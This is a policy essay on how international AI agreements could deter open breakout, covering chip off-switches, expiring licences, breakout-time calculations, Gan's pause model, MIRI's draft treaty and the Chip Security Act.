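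The assumption that states will hide their cheating is most plausible when members gain a lot from the agreement. In Gan's model, each country gets more from a joint pause than from a race, so a country that openly breaks the pause loses that benefit. A state that buys its chips abroad has another reason to avoid an open break, because its chips will age and suppliers can refuse to replace them. Such a state might cheat a little if it thought nobody would notice, but it would have a strong interest in appearing to comply.

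It becomes much less plausible if the state believes that a single training run could bring a decisive advantage. Barnett is especially worried about models that can automate AI research, because a state could make rapid progress by running such a model on the chips it already has. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers an agreement whose members cannot switch off each other's chips, and concludes that a great power would comply mainly for the sake of its reputation. Finke adds that a reputation is especially valuable if states with and without advanced AI still gain from trading with each other, which is uncertain. A state that expects to win outright might not care much what its trading partners think.

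The earlier condition for deterring hidden cheating can be adapted to this case. Let $r$ be the chance that other states stop the run before it finishes. Assume that they then impose a cost $R$, and that a response which comes too late costs the state nothing. The seizure is worth

$$(1-r)\,B - r\,R,$$

and it stops paying only when $r$ is greater than $B/(B+R)$. With $B = 8$ and $R = 30$, a 21 per cent chance of a timely response is enough. If the prize is ten times as large, the chance has to exceed 73 per cent. The numbers are only illustrative, but the chance of a timely response has taken the place of the detection probability. Better seals can raise that chance a little by ending arguments about what happened. They cannot raise it much if governments are slow for other reasons, as they were over North Korea.

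A state may also stop hiding because the agreement is already falling apart. North Korea ended its nuclear freeze a month after its oil shipments stopped, when it had little left to lose by being seen. Members of an AI agreement could reach the same point if a rival left, if promised benefits failed to arrive, or if each began to suspect that the others were about to break out. The monitoring would still work, but members would have little reason to avoid triggering it.

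The third exception is a state that never accepted the rules. Under an export licence, the buyer promises to follow them, but its government may not have. If that government takes over the chips, a broken seal shows only that it has ignored another country's law, which it may be willing to admit openly. It might lose future shipments, but that threat is weaker against a country such as China, which is building its own chip industry. CNAS itself says that on-chip mechanisms need substantial testing before anyone relies on them in more adversarial settings, such as exports of controlled chips to China.

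*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a treaty under which a departing state would have to spend 12 months helping the other members certify that it could no longer develop or run dangerous AI systems. This might work for a state that leaves reluctantly and wants to remain on good terms, but a government that has seized its data centres in order to use them will not help certify that it has lost the ability to do so.

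The notes to the draft mention two alternatives that do not depend on the departing state's goodwill. One is to put important AI infrastructure in third countries, which could confiscate or destroy it if the owner withdrew. This would prevent the owner from seizing its own data centre, but a great power is unlikely to leave its best chips where another government can take them. The other is to build every new chip so that it needs continuing approval from several countries. Those countries could then disable a departing state's chips by withholding approval.

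## Chips that stop working: tamper response, expiring licences and off-switches

If chips needed renewed approval to keep working, a seized data centre would be much less useful to the state that took it. The state could use the chips only until their last approval expired, even if no inspectors were in the country and the government did not care about being detected.

A chip that stops working lowers $B$, the state's gain from an open break, whereas a seal can at best help other governments raise $R$, the state's loss from their response. In the earlier example, $B = 8$ and $R = 5$, so the open break was worth 3. If half of the gain depended on chips that then stopped working, $B$ would fall to 4 and the break would be worth −1, even though the other governments had done no more than before.

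### Enclosures that react when someone opens them

Banks already use devices that erase their own keys. The hardware security modules that guard payment systems often have a fine mesh of conductors around the circuit board, connected to a battery-powered sensor. Drilling through the mesh changes the current. When the sensor detects this, the module erases its keys and can no longer do its job.

In the same way, an AI chip could need a key to start up. Ansari describes a more ambitious design called FlexHEG, short for "flexible hardware-enabled guarantee". A "guarantee processor" in a tamper-proof enclosure sits between the AI chip and the outside world, monitors every instruction and data transfer, and can count the chip's computation. Engineers can harden one enclosure more easily than the whole surface of a chip, but an attacker who gets through it defeats the entire system. Nobody has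 published an estimate of how much the processor would slow the chip down.

A tamper-responding enclosure acts only when someone opens it. If a state seizes a data centre and leaves every casing closed, the chips can still do whatever they could do the day before, including run any program if nothing else restricted them. The enclosure therefore helps against open breakout only if it protects another limit on the chips, such as a cap on computation or a licence that expires.

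A tamper response can also go off by mistake, after a jolt in transit or a battery failure. If this happened to one enclosure in 1,000, an honest operator with 100,000 chips would lose 100 a year, or about $3 million at $30,000 each. Designers can make the sensor less sensitive, but that also makes it easier for an attacker to avoid triggering it.

### Licences that run out

An operating licence works without anyone touching the chip. The chip generates a random number, and its operator sends it to the licensing authority. If the authority approves, it signs the number with a private key and returns it. The chip checks the signature with the matching public key and runs for another period. Each request uses a new number, so an old licence cannot be reused.

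The messages are small enough to carry on a memory stick, so the chip does not need an internet connection. Engineers call this offline licensing. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, explains that permission has to expire by default because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip in an unknown, shielded location. A chip that stops unless it receives an "on" signal avoids this problem, like a train that brakes when the driver lets go of the handle.

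The licence period sets a ceiling on what a state can compute after an open break. The fleet of 100,000 chips performs $4 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP per second, so $d$ days of unexpired licence allow

$$C = 4 \times 10^{19} \times 86{,}400 \times d \approx 3.5 \times 10^{24}\,d \text{ FLOP}.$$

A state would break away just after a renewal if it could. The authority can reduce the benefit of this timing by renewing the chips in rotation, so that on any given day their licences have half a period left on average.

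| Licence period | FLOP left if all chips renew on the same day | FLOP left if renewals are spread evenly |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | $1.0 \times 10^{26}$ | $5.2 \times 10^{25}$ |
| 7 days | $2.4 \times 10^{25}$ | $1.2 \times 10^{25}$ |
| 3 days | $1.0 \times 10^{25}$ | $5.2 \times 10^{24}$ |
| 1 day | $3.5 \times 10^{24}$ | $1.7 \times 10^{24}$ |

A monthly licence would let the state finish a run of $10^{26}$ FLOP before the chips stopped, whereas a daily one would stop the same run at about 3.5 per cent complete.

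Short licences make honest users more vulnerable to a failed connection with the authority, because every service that runs on the chips stops when the licences lapse. Petrie therefore suggests licences that last for days, with satellite links or couriers as a backup. But three days is enough for the fleet to reach the European Union's threshold of $10^{25}$ FLOP, so the parties would have to weigh the risk of an outage against the size of the run they wanted to prevent.

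A licence that lasts a set number of days also needs a clock that the chip's owner cannot turn back. Petrie avoids this by counting operations instead of time. Each licence adds to an allowance that the chip uses up as it works.

This kind of allowance could accumulate, however. Suppose each daily licence covers a full day at top speed, but the chips usually run at 40 per cent of that. After 30 days, the unused allowance would cover 18 days at top speed, or 45 days at the usual rate. The authority would need to cap the allowance, or a state could save up more than a month of computation at its usual rate.

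A simple licence also does not limit what a chip computes while the licence is valid. A state could train a forbidden model in secret and keep renewing its licences, so monitoring is still needed.

### Thousands of switches on one chip

If a chip checks its licence in one place, an attacker needs to defeat only that check. Petrie's embedded off-switches spread the check over thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, throughout the chip. Each block generates its own random number, checks its own licence and keeps its own allowance of operations. The allowance is zero when the chip powers on, rises with each valid licence and falls by one with each operation. While it is zero, the block stops a small but essential part of the chip's work, such as adding numbers or routing data, so the chip computes nothing useful.

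The blocks take up little space. Circuits that check this type of signature need about 9,000 logic gates, or roughly 40,000 transistors at four per gate. Nvidia's H100 has 80 billion transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use

$$\frac{10{,}000 \times 40{,}000}{80 \times 10^{9}} = 0.5\%$$

of them, and Petrie puts the share of the chip's area at about the same figure.

The random numbers are 128 bits long. If a million chips had 10,000 blocks each, and every block used two licences a day for five years, they would use about $3.7 \times 10^{13}$ licences. The chance that a new number matched any earlier one would then be about $10^{-25}$. The chip stores only the public key, which can check licences but cannot produce them, so it holds no secret for an attacker to copy.

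Defenders of computer systems usually have to stop every attack, while an attacker needs to succeed only once. Petrie argues that the blocks reverse this, since an attacker has to get past thousands of them without damaging the circuits they control. If an attacker succeeds with any one block 99.9 per cent of the time, the chance of succeeding with all 10,000 is $0.999^{10{,}000}$, or about 1 in 22,000, so a fleet of 100,000 chips would yield four or five working ones.

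That calculation overstates the design's security in two ways. Manufacturers already sell chips with faulty sections switched off, so an attacker might be able to use a chip with some blocks still locked. The calculation also treats the chance of unlocking each block as independent, although a method that works on one block may work on every identical copy.

### A state with laboratories and no inspectors

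Petrie designed the blocks mainly against a secret, non-state project with about a billion dollars to spend. Petrie calls a state that openly attacks chips in its own possession the "ambitious" case. Such a state has plenty of time and may have helped make the chips.

If the state has to alter each chip physically, the large number of chips protects the other side by slowing the work. With 100 teams that each need a week per chip, freeing 100,000 chips would take 1,000 weeks, or about 19 years. Freeing 1,000 chips would take ten weeks, but those chips would then need most of a year to reach $10^{25}$ FLOP. Petrie adds that the circuits on advanced chips are too fine for most common editing tools, and that designers can place the security circuits right beside the essential ones, so that a slip ruins the chip.

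A single flaw could free all the chips at once. It might be a mistake in how the blocks check licences, a stolen signing key, a weakness that someone planted during manufacture, or an advance in codebreaking. Finding it takes the same work whether there are a thousand chips or a million.

Petrie has a reply to each. A chip can carry several kinds of block that rely on different forms of cryptography, and the authority can use different signing keys for different batches. Auditors can take apart a random sample of finished chips and compare them with the approved design. One kind of block compares parts of a long stored secret instead of using cryptography. Every licence reveals a little of the secret, so the block would gradually become less secure. After five years of monthly licences, an attacker could guess the rest of the secret in about a year.

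These replies make a universal flaw less likely but cannot rule it out, and a flaw would be hard to repair. The blocks are fixed circuits, so a mistake found after the sale cannot be corrected. The manufacturer can update firmware, the basic software built into a chip, but a state that has broken away will not install the update.

The state would probably look for the flaw long before it broke away, while it still had to hide. Tamper evidence is useful again at that stage, because a laboratory has to take chips apart to study them, but the laboratory may need only ten. If ten of 100,000 chips were missing or altered, inspectors who checked a random sample of 300 would miss all ten 97 per cent of the time. They would have to account for every chip, and the state could still study smuggled ones.

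### Old chips and home-made chips

An off-switch works only on chips that have one. Petrie cites an estimate by Luke Emberson and David Owen that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips doubles every ten months. If that growth continued and every new chip had an off-switch, the older chips' share of that total would fall to about 6 per cent in 40 months.

But the absolute number matters more than the share. A state that kept 100,000 old H100s could still reach $10^{26}$ FLOP in 29 days, however many locked chips the rest of the world had bought. Commercial operators retire old chips when newer ones do the same work with less electricity, but a government in a hurry would accept the higher bill. An agreement would have to keep the old chips under inspection until they were destroyed or wore out, but many of them have no known owner.

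Domestic production is harder to control because no foreign authority can install a switch in a chip that a state designs and makes for itself. Ansari warns that by the time the mechanisms are ready, chipmaking may no longer be concentrated in a few countries. A treaty could require every manufacturer to include the blocks and let the other parties audit designs and finished chips. That would work while the state cooperated, and an advanced chip factory is difficult to hide. After an open break, the state could start making unlocked chips. This would not give it immediate use of the chips it had seized, and the new computing power would come later because advanced chips take months to manufacture.

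### Who holds the switch

In August 2025 NVIDIA, the largest maker of AI chips, published *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, which states that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". The post notes that the chips run in medical scanners, air-traffic radar and self-driving cars. It was written by David Reber, the company's chief security officer, who cited the Clipper Chip as a warning, according to CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor “Kill Switch” in AI Chips*. The Clipper Chip was a 1990s US government plan for encryption chips whose keys officials could obtain, and it failed after researchers found a flaw and the public objected.

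Nvidia's statement was a response to China as much as to Washington. PC Gamer's *There is no such thing as a good secret backdoor says Nvidia* reports that China's Cyberspace Administration had summoned the company over whether its H20 chip contained a backdoor. Nvidia made the H20 for Chinese customers under American export limits, and had only just regained permission to sell it there. It therefore had a commercial reason to deny that any such control existed or should exist.

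Its security argument still needs an answer, because anyone who stole the signing key could run every chip that depended on it. If an attacker destroyed all copies of the key, those chips would stop permanently. Petrie recommends keeping backups in several places to guard against destruction, although each backup is another copy that a thief could steal.

Other parts of the objection are weaker. A licence disclosed to buyers and described in a treaty is not a secret backdoor, and a rule could cover data-centre chips while exempting scanners and cars. But disclosure would not satisfy China if Washington alone could refuse to renew the licence. The Chinese government has already summoned Nvidia over a suspected off-switch, so it would probably not buy chips that openly include one, and it would have one more reason to make its own.

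To address this concern, Petrie suggests splitting control of the signing key so that several independent parties have to cooperate to issue a licence. Who can switch off whom then depends on how many parties must agree. Suppose five governments each hold a share and any three can renew. Two hostile governments could not shut down a state that had kept the rules. A state that broke away could not renew its own licences with one ally's help, but with two loyal allies it could keep its chips running indefinitely. If all five had to agree, no such alliance could protect a violator, but any one government could stop everybody's chips over an unrelated quarrel.

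Under this scheme, if governments cannot agree on a response, the licences expire and the chips stop working. By contrast, the Security Council imposed no sanctions on North Korea in 2003 because its members could not agree.

### The Chip Security Act

The United States Congress is considering a much milder measure, the Chip Security Act, which would make exporters verify that their advanced chips have not ended up in forbidden countries. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, according to wtfvote.us' *Chip Security Act*. In June the bill's sponsor proposed adding a version to the annual defence bill (Huizenga, 2026, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*).

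That version gives the Commerce Department a year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" for exported data-centre chips. Site audits would count, as would a trusted company's statement that all its chips are accounted for, or a signal that lets a trusted server check a chip's location. The text states that nothing in it directs the department to require mechanisms that hinder a chip's functioning, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". It also does not direct the department to require location checks that need new hardware. According to *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, an earlier draft similarly avoided any suggestion of mandatory kill switches and prohibited features that could disable a chip without due process.

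The wording does not amount to a ban on off-switches. The department would also have to study stronger methods, including ways to prevent tampering and unauthorised use, and could require them later. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) calculates from the committee's version that this could take about four years after enactment. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, also objects that the audits need only be "periodic", which would let a cheat move chips before the auditors arrived.

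The Act would be useful against smugglers, who have to hide. It would do no more than a seal against a government that openly takes over its data centres, because the chips would stop reporting their location but keep computing. The amendment would also let the department waive the rules if foreign chips without such mechanisms became common enough to put American companies at a disadvantage, so its drafters had evidently considered that other countries might make their own chips.

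In November 2026 the Act was one of three chip-security bills that might go into the Senate's defence bill, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Rehman expected the final text in December. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for a group of bills to further restrict chip sales to China, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). The committee's members want those measures in the defence bill.

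Nvidia has meanwhile taken some steps towards tracking its chips. Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who once designed chips, told MIT Technology Review that company representatives had privately said they could implement the Act's measures. The industry association Nvidia belongs to had called them "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require cloud companies outside the United States that rent out its chips to use its location tool (Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*). The tool already covers more than 100,000 chips. It shows where a chip is but does not switch it off.

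Foster wants to go further. Reuters reported in 2025 that Foster was planning a bill to stop chips from starting up without a proper export licence. Newsroom America reports that Foster now intends to introduce a bill in the new year requiring a licence to operate an advanced chip. This would be much closer to the operating licence described above, although Washington alone would control the off-switch.

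### How soon such chips could exist

Location tracking is much closer to use than any off-switch. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the Act, points to working prototypes of location verification on H100 chips. Ansari found no working prototypes of on-chip FLOP counting.

With deployment time added, CNAS's 2024 estimate is five and a half to eight years. If the leading firms started in January 2027, enough governed chips would be in use by some point between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. The estimate covers the engineering but not the time governments would need to agree on who holds the keys.

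A firmware licence could be ready sooner because it uses security hardware that chips already contain. Petrie proposed one before the embedded blocks and considers it the fastest route to a hardware-backed off-switch. But it could have a single point of failure, which a state's laboratories would be well equipped to attack.

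## How long other states would have to respond

Chips with off-switches are unlikely to be in wide use before the 2030s, and a great power may never accept them. Without them, other governments have only the time between learning of an open break and the moment the state finishes what it broke away to build. For uranium, outsiders can calculate that time from the number of centrifuges and the enrichment work still to do. The equivalent formula for AI would be

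$$T = \frac{C}{N \times s},$$

where $C$ is the computation needed to train the forbidden model, $N$ is the number of chips and $s$ is the speed of each. Inspectors can count the chips and look up their speed, but $C$ is much harder to pin down.

### Why the estimate is less certain than for uranium

Nobody knows how much computation it takes to produce a dangerous AI model, whereas the work needed to make bomb material is known and does not change from year to year. MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, acknowledges this uncertainty and therefore sets its ban low, at $10^{24}$ FLOP. The fleet of 100,000 H100s in the earlier example would pass that figure in seven hours.

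Better algorithms also reduce $C$, sometimes suddenly. The draft cites an estimate that the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, alone reduced $C$ by a factor of 7.2. If outsiders had estimated a state's breakout time at one year, a similar discovery would cut it to about 51 days.

AI progress also speeds itself up. Unlike enriched uranium, which does not help anyone enrich more, AI models help researchers build better models. Gan uses a capability scale that runs from a model that automates machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. In Gan's scenario, a developer at full speed takes 15 months to cover the first half of the scale and three months to cover the second. A limit set halfway up the scale would therefore leave other states about three months to respond.

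A state may not have to train a model from scratch. If it has a copy of a frontier model's weights (the numbers that training produces), it needs only the computation for the next step in development. It could steal the weights, download a published model, or take the weights from a company on its own territory.

Finally, the number of chips keeps growing. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* considers a plan that would hold back AI software for years while data centres multiplied. By its figures, the world's computing power would grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. By the plan's own estimate, each tenfold increase makes an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors, about five times as fast. At that rate, an explosion that would have taken a year could take two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. Gan assumes instead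 that research speed rises with the square root of computing power, which would give about five weeks in 2033 and four days in 2040. Both rates are assumptions, and the resulting times for 2040 differ by a factor of six.

### Gan's model of a pause

Gan asks how long two rivals could keep up a pause in frontier development if each feared that the other would secretly carry on. One country leads and the other is six months behind. The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, which means picking up what the leader has already worked out. If the leader stops and the follower doesn't, the follower catches up after roughly

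$$T = \frac{1}{\delta}\,\ln\!\left(1 + \frac{\delta G}{a}\right)$$

months, where $G$ is the gap in capability, $a$ is the speed of the follower's own research, and $\delta$ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month. Diffusion provides about four-fifths of the follower's progress at first, but it fades as the gap closes because there is less left to copy. The follower therefore needs 12 months to make up a lead of six. (The formula treats $a$ as constant. In the full model, the follower's research speeds up.)

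The pause freezes capability but lets data centre construction continue. Gan assumes that computing power keeps doubling every six months, so a follower that starts cheating later has more chips and closes the same gap in less time.

| Months into the pause | Catch-up time (months) | Findings per month needed to deter cheating | Do both countries still gain from the agreement? |
|---|---|---|---|
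| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | No |

The third column measures how intensively the countries monitor each other. If one cheats, monitors discover it at random, at an average rate of $m$ findings per month. The chance that they do so within $w$ months is $1 - e^{-mw}$. With the payoffs given earlier, that chance has to reach 32 per cent, which requires

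$$m \ge \frac{0.383}{w}.$$

Here $w$ is the catch-up time minus the time the leader needs to restart its own programme. Gan's main example sets the restart time at zero. Gan calls $w$ the response window but counts it from the start of the secret advance, so the monitors have to find the cheating within that window.

Neither country will spend more on monitoring than it gains from the pause. In the example, each gains 1.5 compared with racing and pays 27 for each unit of $m$, so it will accept at most $1.5/27$, or about 0.056 findings per month. At that rate, deterrence needs a window of at least $0.383/0.0556 = 6.89$ months, which Gan calls the critical window. The follower's catch-up time falls below this 18.9 months into the pause. After that, the countries could still deter cheating, but the monitoring would cost them more than they gain from the pause.

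If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could last until month 31.8 of a planned 36. After that, the pause would end before a cheater could catch up. If monitoring cost twice as much, the agreement could not start. Slow reactions would also shorten the agreement. A leader that needed two months to restart could rely on it only until month 10.9.

Rivals have less time to respond when they are more evenly matched. A follower that has as much computing power as the leader but is still six months behind catches up in 4.4 months. Deterring that follower takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Neither side would pay for that much at the original price, but both would at half the price.

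These dates depend on Gan's illustrative payoffs and on treating the leader as the loser once the follower passes the frozen frontier. In Gan's own simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the leader, but the leader restarts on schedule after 36 months and still reaches the top of the scale first, in month 39.6. Cheating is decisive only if the follower can do something important with its temporary lead, such as using it against the other country before losing it.

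### When the state announces the break

A leader facing a secret advance has to detect it and restart before the follower catches up. If $D$ is the time to detection and $\ell$ the time needed to restart, the leader needs

$$D + \ell < T.$$

An announcement reduces $D$ to zero. If the follower openly broke the pause in month 24, the leader would have the full 5.74 months to restart. The follower would then get a race worth 1.0 instead of a pause worth 2.5, so it would do better to keep the agreement. The cost of monitoring no longer matters, and neither does the deadline at month 18.9. In this model, an open break is easier to deter than a secret one, provided the leader responds in time.

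That condition becomes harder to meet as computing power grows. For the follower with equal computing power, catch-up time drops from 4.4 months at the start of the pause to 2.4 after one year and 1.2 after two. A leader that needed two months to restart would become too slow during the second year. A real restart could take longer, because the engineers may have found other work and the chips may be in use for customers.

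The leader might also decide not to restart. Gan's main example assumes fairly mild risks, but Gan also ran the game with those of the underlying scenario, in which a race from the start of the pause has an 80 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe. At those odds the leader would rather stay paused, even while the other state advances, than join a race that would probably destroy both. Its threat to restart becomes believable only after 6.1 months of safety research have made racing less dangerous, and the agreement then holds only until month 10.4. A government that fears AI enough to want a pause may therefore be unable to threaten a race convincingly, and would need some way to stop the other state instead.

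### Limits based on breakout time

One proposal, published in September 2026 before that month's meeting between Trump and Xi, would adapt the one-year target of the 2015 Iran deal to AI. It would set the limit far enough below the point at which models become dangerous that a skilled, well-funded team would need at least two to three years to get from permitted models to dangerous ones. It defines dangerous models as those that can improve themselves without human help or enable attacks with biological weapons.

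The proposal gives two main reasons for such a large margin. First, progress accelerates, so going from 80 to 100 per cent of the way to a dangerous model takes less time than going from 60 to 80. Second, estimates may be badly wrong. Governments could still react if a planned three years turned out to be one, but they might not be able to if a planned one year turned out to be four months. The supervising authority could also adjust the limit, for example by lowering the permitted capability or the number of chips anyone may hold if someone leaked a better training method.

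In September the proposal estimated that fully self-improving AI was only one to two years away, so freezing development would not have been enough to reach the target. It therefore suggests deleting some of the strongest models, including OpenAI's GPT-6. But nobody can recall the models that companies have already published, and the proposal estimated that these were six to eight months behind the leading ones. Even if every more advanced model disappeared, the margin would be 18 to 32 months at the same pace of progress. The parties would probably have to cut the number of chips as well.

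The target would also be difficult to enforce. Inspectors can weigh uranium, but they cannot measure how far a model is from improving itself, so each side could defend the estimate that suited it. The country with the best models would lose the most from deletion, and could not be sure that its rival had deleted every copy. Each later reduction in the limit would require companies to destroy more products that customers were using.

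### Measures a state cannot quickly undo

Technical limits make an open breakout take longer only if the state cannot remove them as soon as it has expelled the inspectors. One proposed safeguard regularly clears the chips' memory so that a long training run loses its progress. A state that has seized its data centres can switch this off, and it can also replace the slow links between pods of chips.

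The delays below are rough estimates. All except the one for new data centres assume that the state has already prepared its staff and equipment.

| Measure | What the state must do after an open break | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Cameras, seals and network monitors | Disconnect or ignore them | Almost none |
| Regular memory wipes | Turn off the equipment that triggers them | Almost none |
| Slow cables between chips | Fit faster ones | The time it takes to rewire |
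| Deleted models | Train them again or find a copy | About a month for a $10^{26}$ FLOP run on 100,000 H100s, or none with a copy |
| Dismantled data centres | Build new ones | About 4 to 12 months |
| Chips held abroad | Buy or make replacements | Depends on its suppliers and its own chip industry |
| Destroyed chips and chip factories | Rebuild the supply chain | Perhaps a decade or more |

Finke, citing Epoch AI, reports that the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, and that the fastest planned for a site drawing a gigawatt of power is 12 months. Even a state that had kept its chips in a warehouse would need that long to build a data centre for them.

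Deleting models and limiting chips work better together, as did the limits on centrifuges and uranium stocks in the Iran deal. Deleting a model gains little time if the state still has 100,000 chips to retrain it. With only 10,000 chips, retraining takes more than nine months.

Some measures that help inspectors also make it easier for a government to seize the chips. MIRI's draft treaty bans clusters of more than 16 H100s, or their equivalent, outside monitored facilities. Sixteen of these chips would need about five years to reach $10^{24}$ FLOP, so the rule makes small hidden clusters much less useful. But it also gathers nearly all the other chips into large sites that the government can take over. Scattering the chips would slow an open breakout, but inspectors would then have to watch thousands of places.

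The draft concedes that breakout may be too quick if the chips still exist. It considers destroying the chips and shutting down production, but questions whether the longer breakout time would be worth losing the benefits of existing AI. According to the draft, strong verification should be enough if it is backed by the will to enforce the rules.

Forethought leans towards a middle course that would stop the construction of new chips and factories while letting software improve slowly. Governments could allow more chips later if that proved safe, but would find it very hard to destroy valuable chips they had already built. However, software leaks to secret projects more easily than chips do. Large models that reason in readable text may also be safer than smaller, more efficient ones whose reasoning people cannot follow. A hidden stockpile of chips also gives a greater advantage when there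 are fewer declared chips.

### How a state may leave

Finke recommends four months' notice for withdrawal, based on the shortest construction time for a data centre. Finke considers a country outside the agreement that acquires enough chips to match the leading members and starts to build. Members would need to be free of their limits before that country finished. Four months is short for a treaty, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements in a study Finke cites. It would give other states some warning of a lawful exit, but the calculation does not cover a departing state whose data centres are already running.

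During the 12 months' notice that MIRI's draft requires, the departing state would have to hand over its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment, or make them permanently unusable. MIRI says it found no comparable requirement in earlier treaties. A state that refused would at least be clearly violating the agreement. A state that left would also remain subject to the same countermeasures as a member, so other governments would not face the doubt they had over North Korea about punishing a lawful exit.

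The two proposals differ on how easily states should be able to leave a treaty. Finke expects governments to change their minds about AI more often than about other matters, and argues that a treaty that gives them too little freedom to leave makes violations more likely. A long and burdensome exit procedure gives other states more time if the departing state follows it, but also gives that state more reason to skip it.

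### Sanctions, sabotage and force

The draft treaty's Article XII lets members take "Protective Actions" when there is credible evidence that someone is developing superintelligence or about to start. These include cyberattacks, chip seizures, and military strikes on AI hardware. Members should normally try sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council first, but may skip those steps in an emergency. An attacker must publish its purpose, its targets and the conditions under which it will stop, and may not use the action to take territory or overthrow a government. The treaty's Executive Council reviews the action afterwards.

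Members can act without a vote, so a deadlock like the one in the Security Council over North Korea could not prevent a response. But inspecting a suspicious site requires the consensus of the Executive Council, whose first members would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own sites. Under these rules, a government could find it easier to justify an attack than to get a site inspected.

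The draft's ordinary dispute procedure would be too slow for an open breakout. It gives an accused state 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself. In five days, the example fleet could perform $1.7 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, 17 times the threshold for the draft's ban. The authors acknowledge that the five days may have to be shortened.

Escalation is a more serious problem. Members promise not to treat a justified attack as aggression or to retaliate, but a state that has openly abandoned the treaty has abandoned that promise too. The draft cites attacks on Iraq and Iran as precedents, but neither country had nuclear weapons. A strike on data centres in China or the United States could start a nuclear war. An attacker might also act too early, because the draft allows action against a state that merely intends to begin, and a short breakout time leaves little opportunity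 to check. The authors reply that countries will defend themselves whatever a treaty permits, and that clear rules strengthen deterrence and make abuse less likely.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, tries to reduce this danger in *AI 2040: Plan A* (July 2026), which describes a deal between the United States and China to slow AI development and reach superintelligence in about 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its authors, explained in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* that if the deal broke down, each country could destroy the computing power the other had built since the deal began, so a new race would start from roughly the old level.

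The United States and China could each disable the other's new data centres through off-switches in the chips, or destroy them without bloodshed if they stood in third countries. American ones might be in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. The authors call this "mutually assured compute destruction". They put the chance that governments adopt Plan A, or something like it, at 5 to 20 per cent.

Plan A's creators worry less about secret projects. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* reports that they expect governments to locate 98.5 per cent of existing chips, and calculate that a project using the remaining 1.5 per cent would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. *five counterintuitive insights from plan a*, written by one of the creators, argues that a breakdown of the deal seems the bigger and more underrated risk.

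Critics doubt that the plan would work in a crisis. To respond within days, each government would have to trust the evidence and act on it. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that China's political system is badly suited to independent auditing, and that the United States is much less able to direct companies and infrastructure quickly. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan explains in detail how each side could destroy the other's chips but contains no procedures for making decisions. The host countries also might not let a foreign power destroy an industry on their soil.

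Forethought sees three difficulties for other states: detecting the violation, destroying the chips before it is too late, and being willing to do so. An announcement by the violating state solves only the first. By then, that state could already have disabled the off-switches, moved troops to defend its data centres, and copied its best models to a safe place.

Forethought worries most about whether other states would be willing to respond. If the United States broke the deal and China destroyed the American data centres, the United States would destroy China's in return. Under Plan A, China would have more than half as much computing power as the United States by 2040. Once both sides had destroyed the new data centres, each would have only the chips stored since before the deal, leaving China with a tenth of the United States' computing power. China would weaken its own position by carrying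 out the threat, while the United States could keep any lead it had already gained. To prevent rapid rebuilding, the two countries would also have to destroy each other's chip factories and robots, which by then would make up most of their economies.

Forethought suggests that governments could eventually program reliable AI systems to bomb data centres as soon as they detect a violation, without a human decision. That would remove the delay and make the threat easier to believe, but a false alarm could destroy much of the world economy before anyone could intervene. It would also conflict with the agreement on human involvement that the United States says Trump and Xi reached in Shenzhen.

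## Are limits enforced by chips more stable than limits that are only monitored?

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) argues that limits that are only monitored would probably be more stable than limits enforced by chips. In a ruleset-based agreement, the chips themselves block forbidden work, under rules that no single state can change. A chip might, for example, block the training of a model with more than a set amount of computation unless the model had passed safety checks. This kind of enforcement has the advantage of not relying on governments, which may hesitate to punish an open break. In a verification-based agreement, devices and inspectors only report what the chips are doing. The paper considers this more stable because a state whose own chips are free can drop its limits as soon as its rival does.

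### When breaking away pays

Their model has two rival states or blocs that have agreed to hold back. Either can stay in the agreement or break away first and restart the race. The agreement holds if

$$U(W) \times (1 - P(\text{doom})) \times P(W \mid D) < 1.$$

The 1 on the right is the value to each state of keeping the agreement and the present balance of power. $U(W)$ is the value of winning the race, on the same scale. $P(\text{doom})$ is the chance that an uncontrolled race ends in a catastrophe for both sides, such as a great-power war or a loss of control over AI. $P(W \mid D)$ is the chance that the first state to break away wins the race, if there is no catastrophe. Losing the race and catastrophe both count as 0, so the left side is the average value a state can expect from breaking away.

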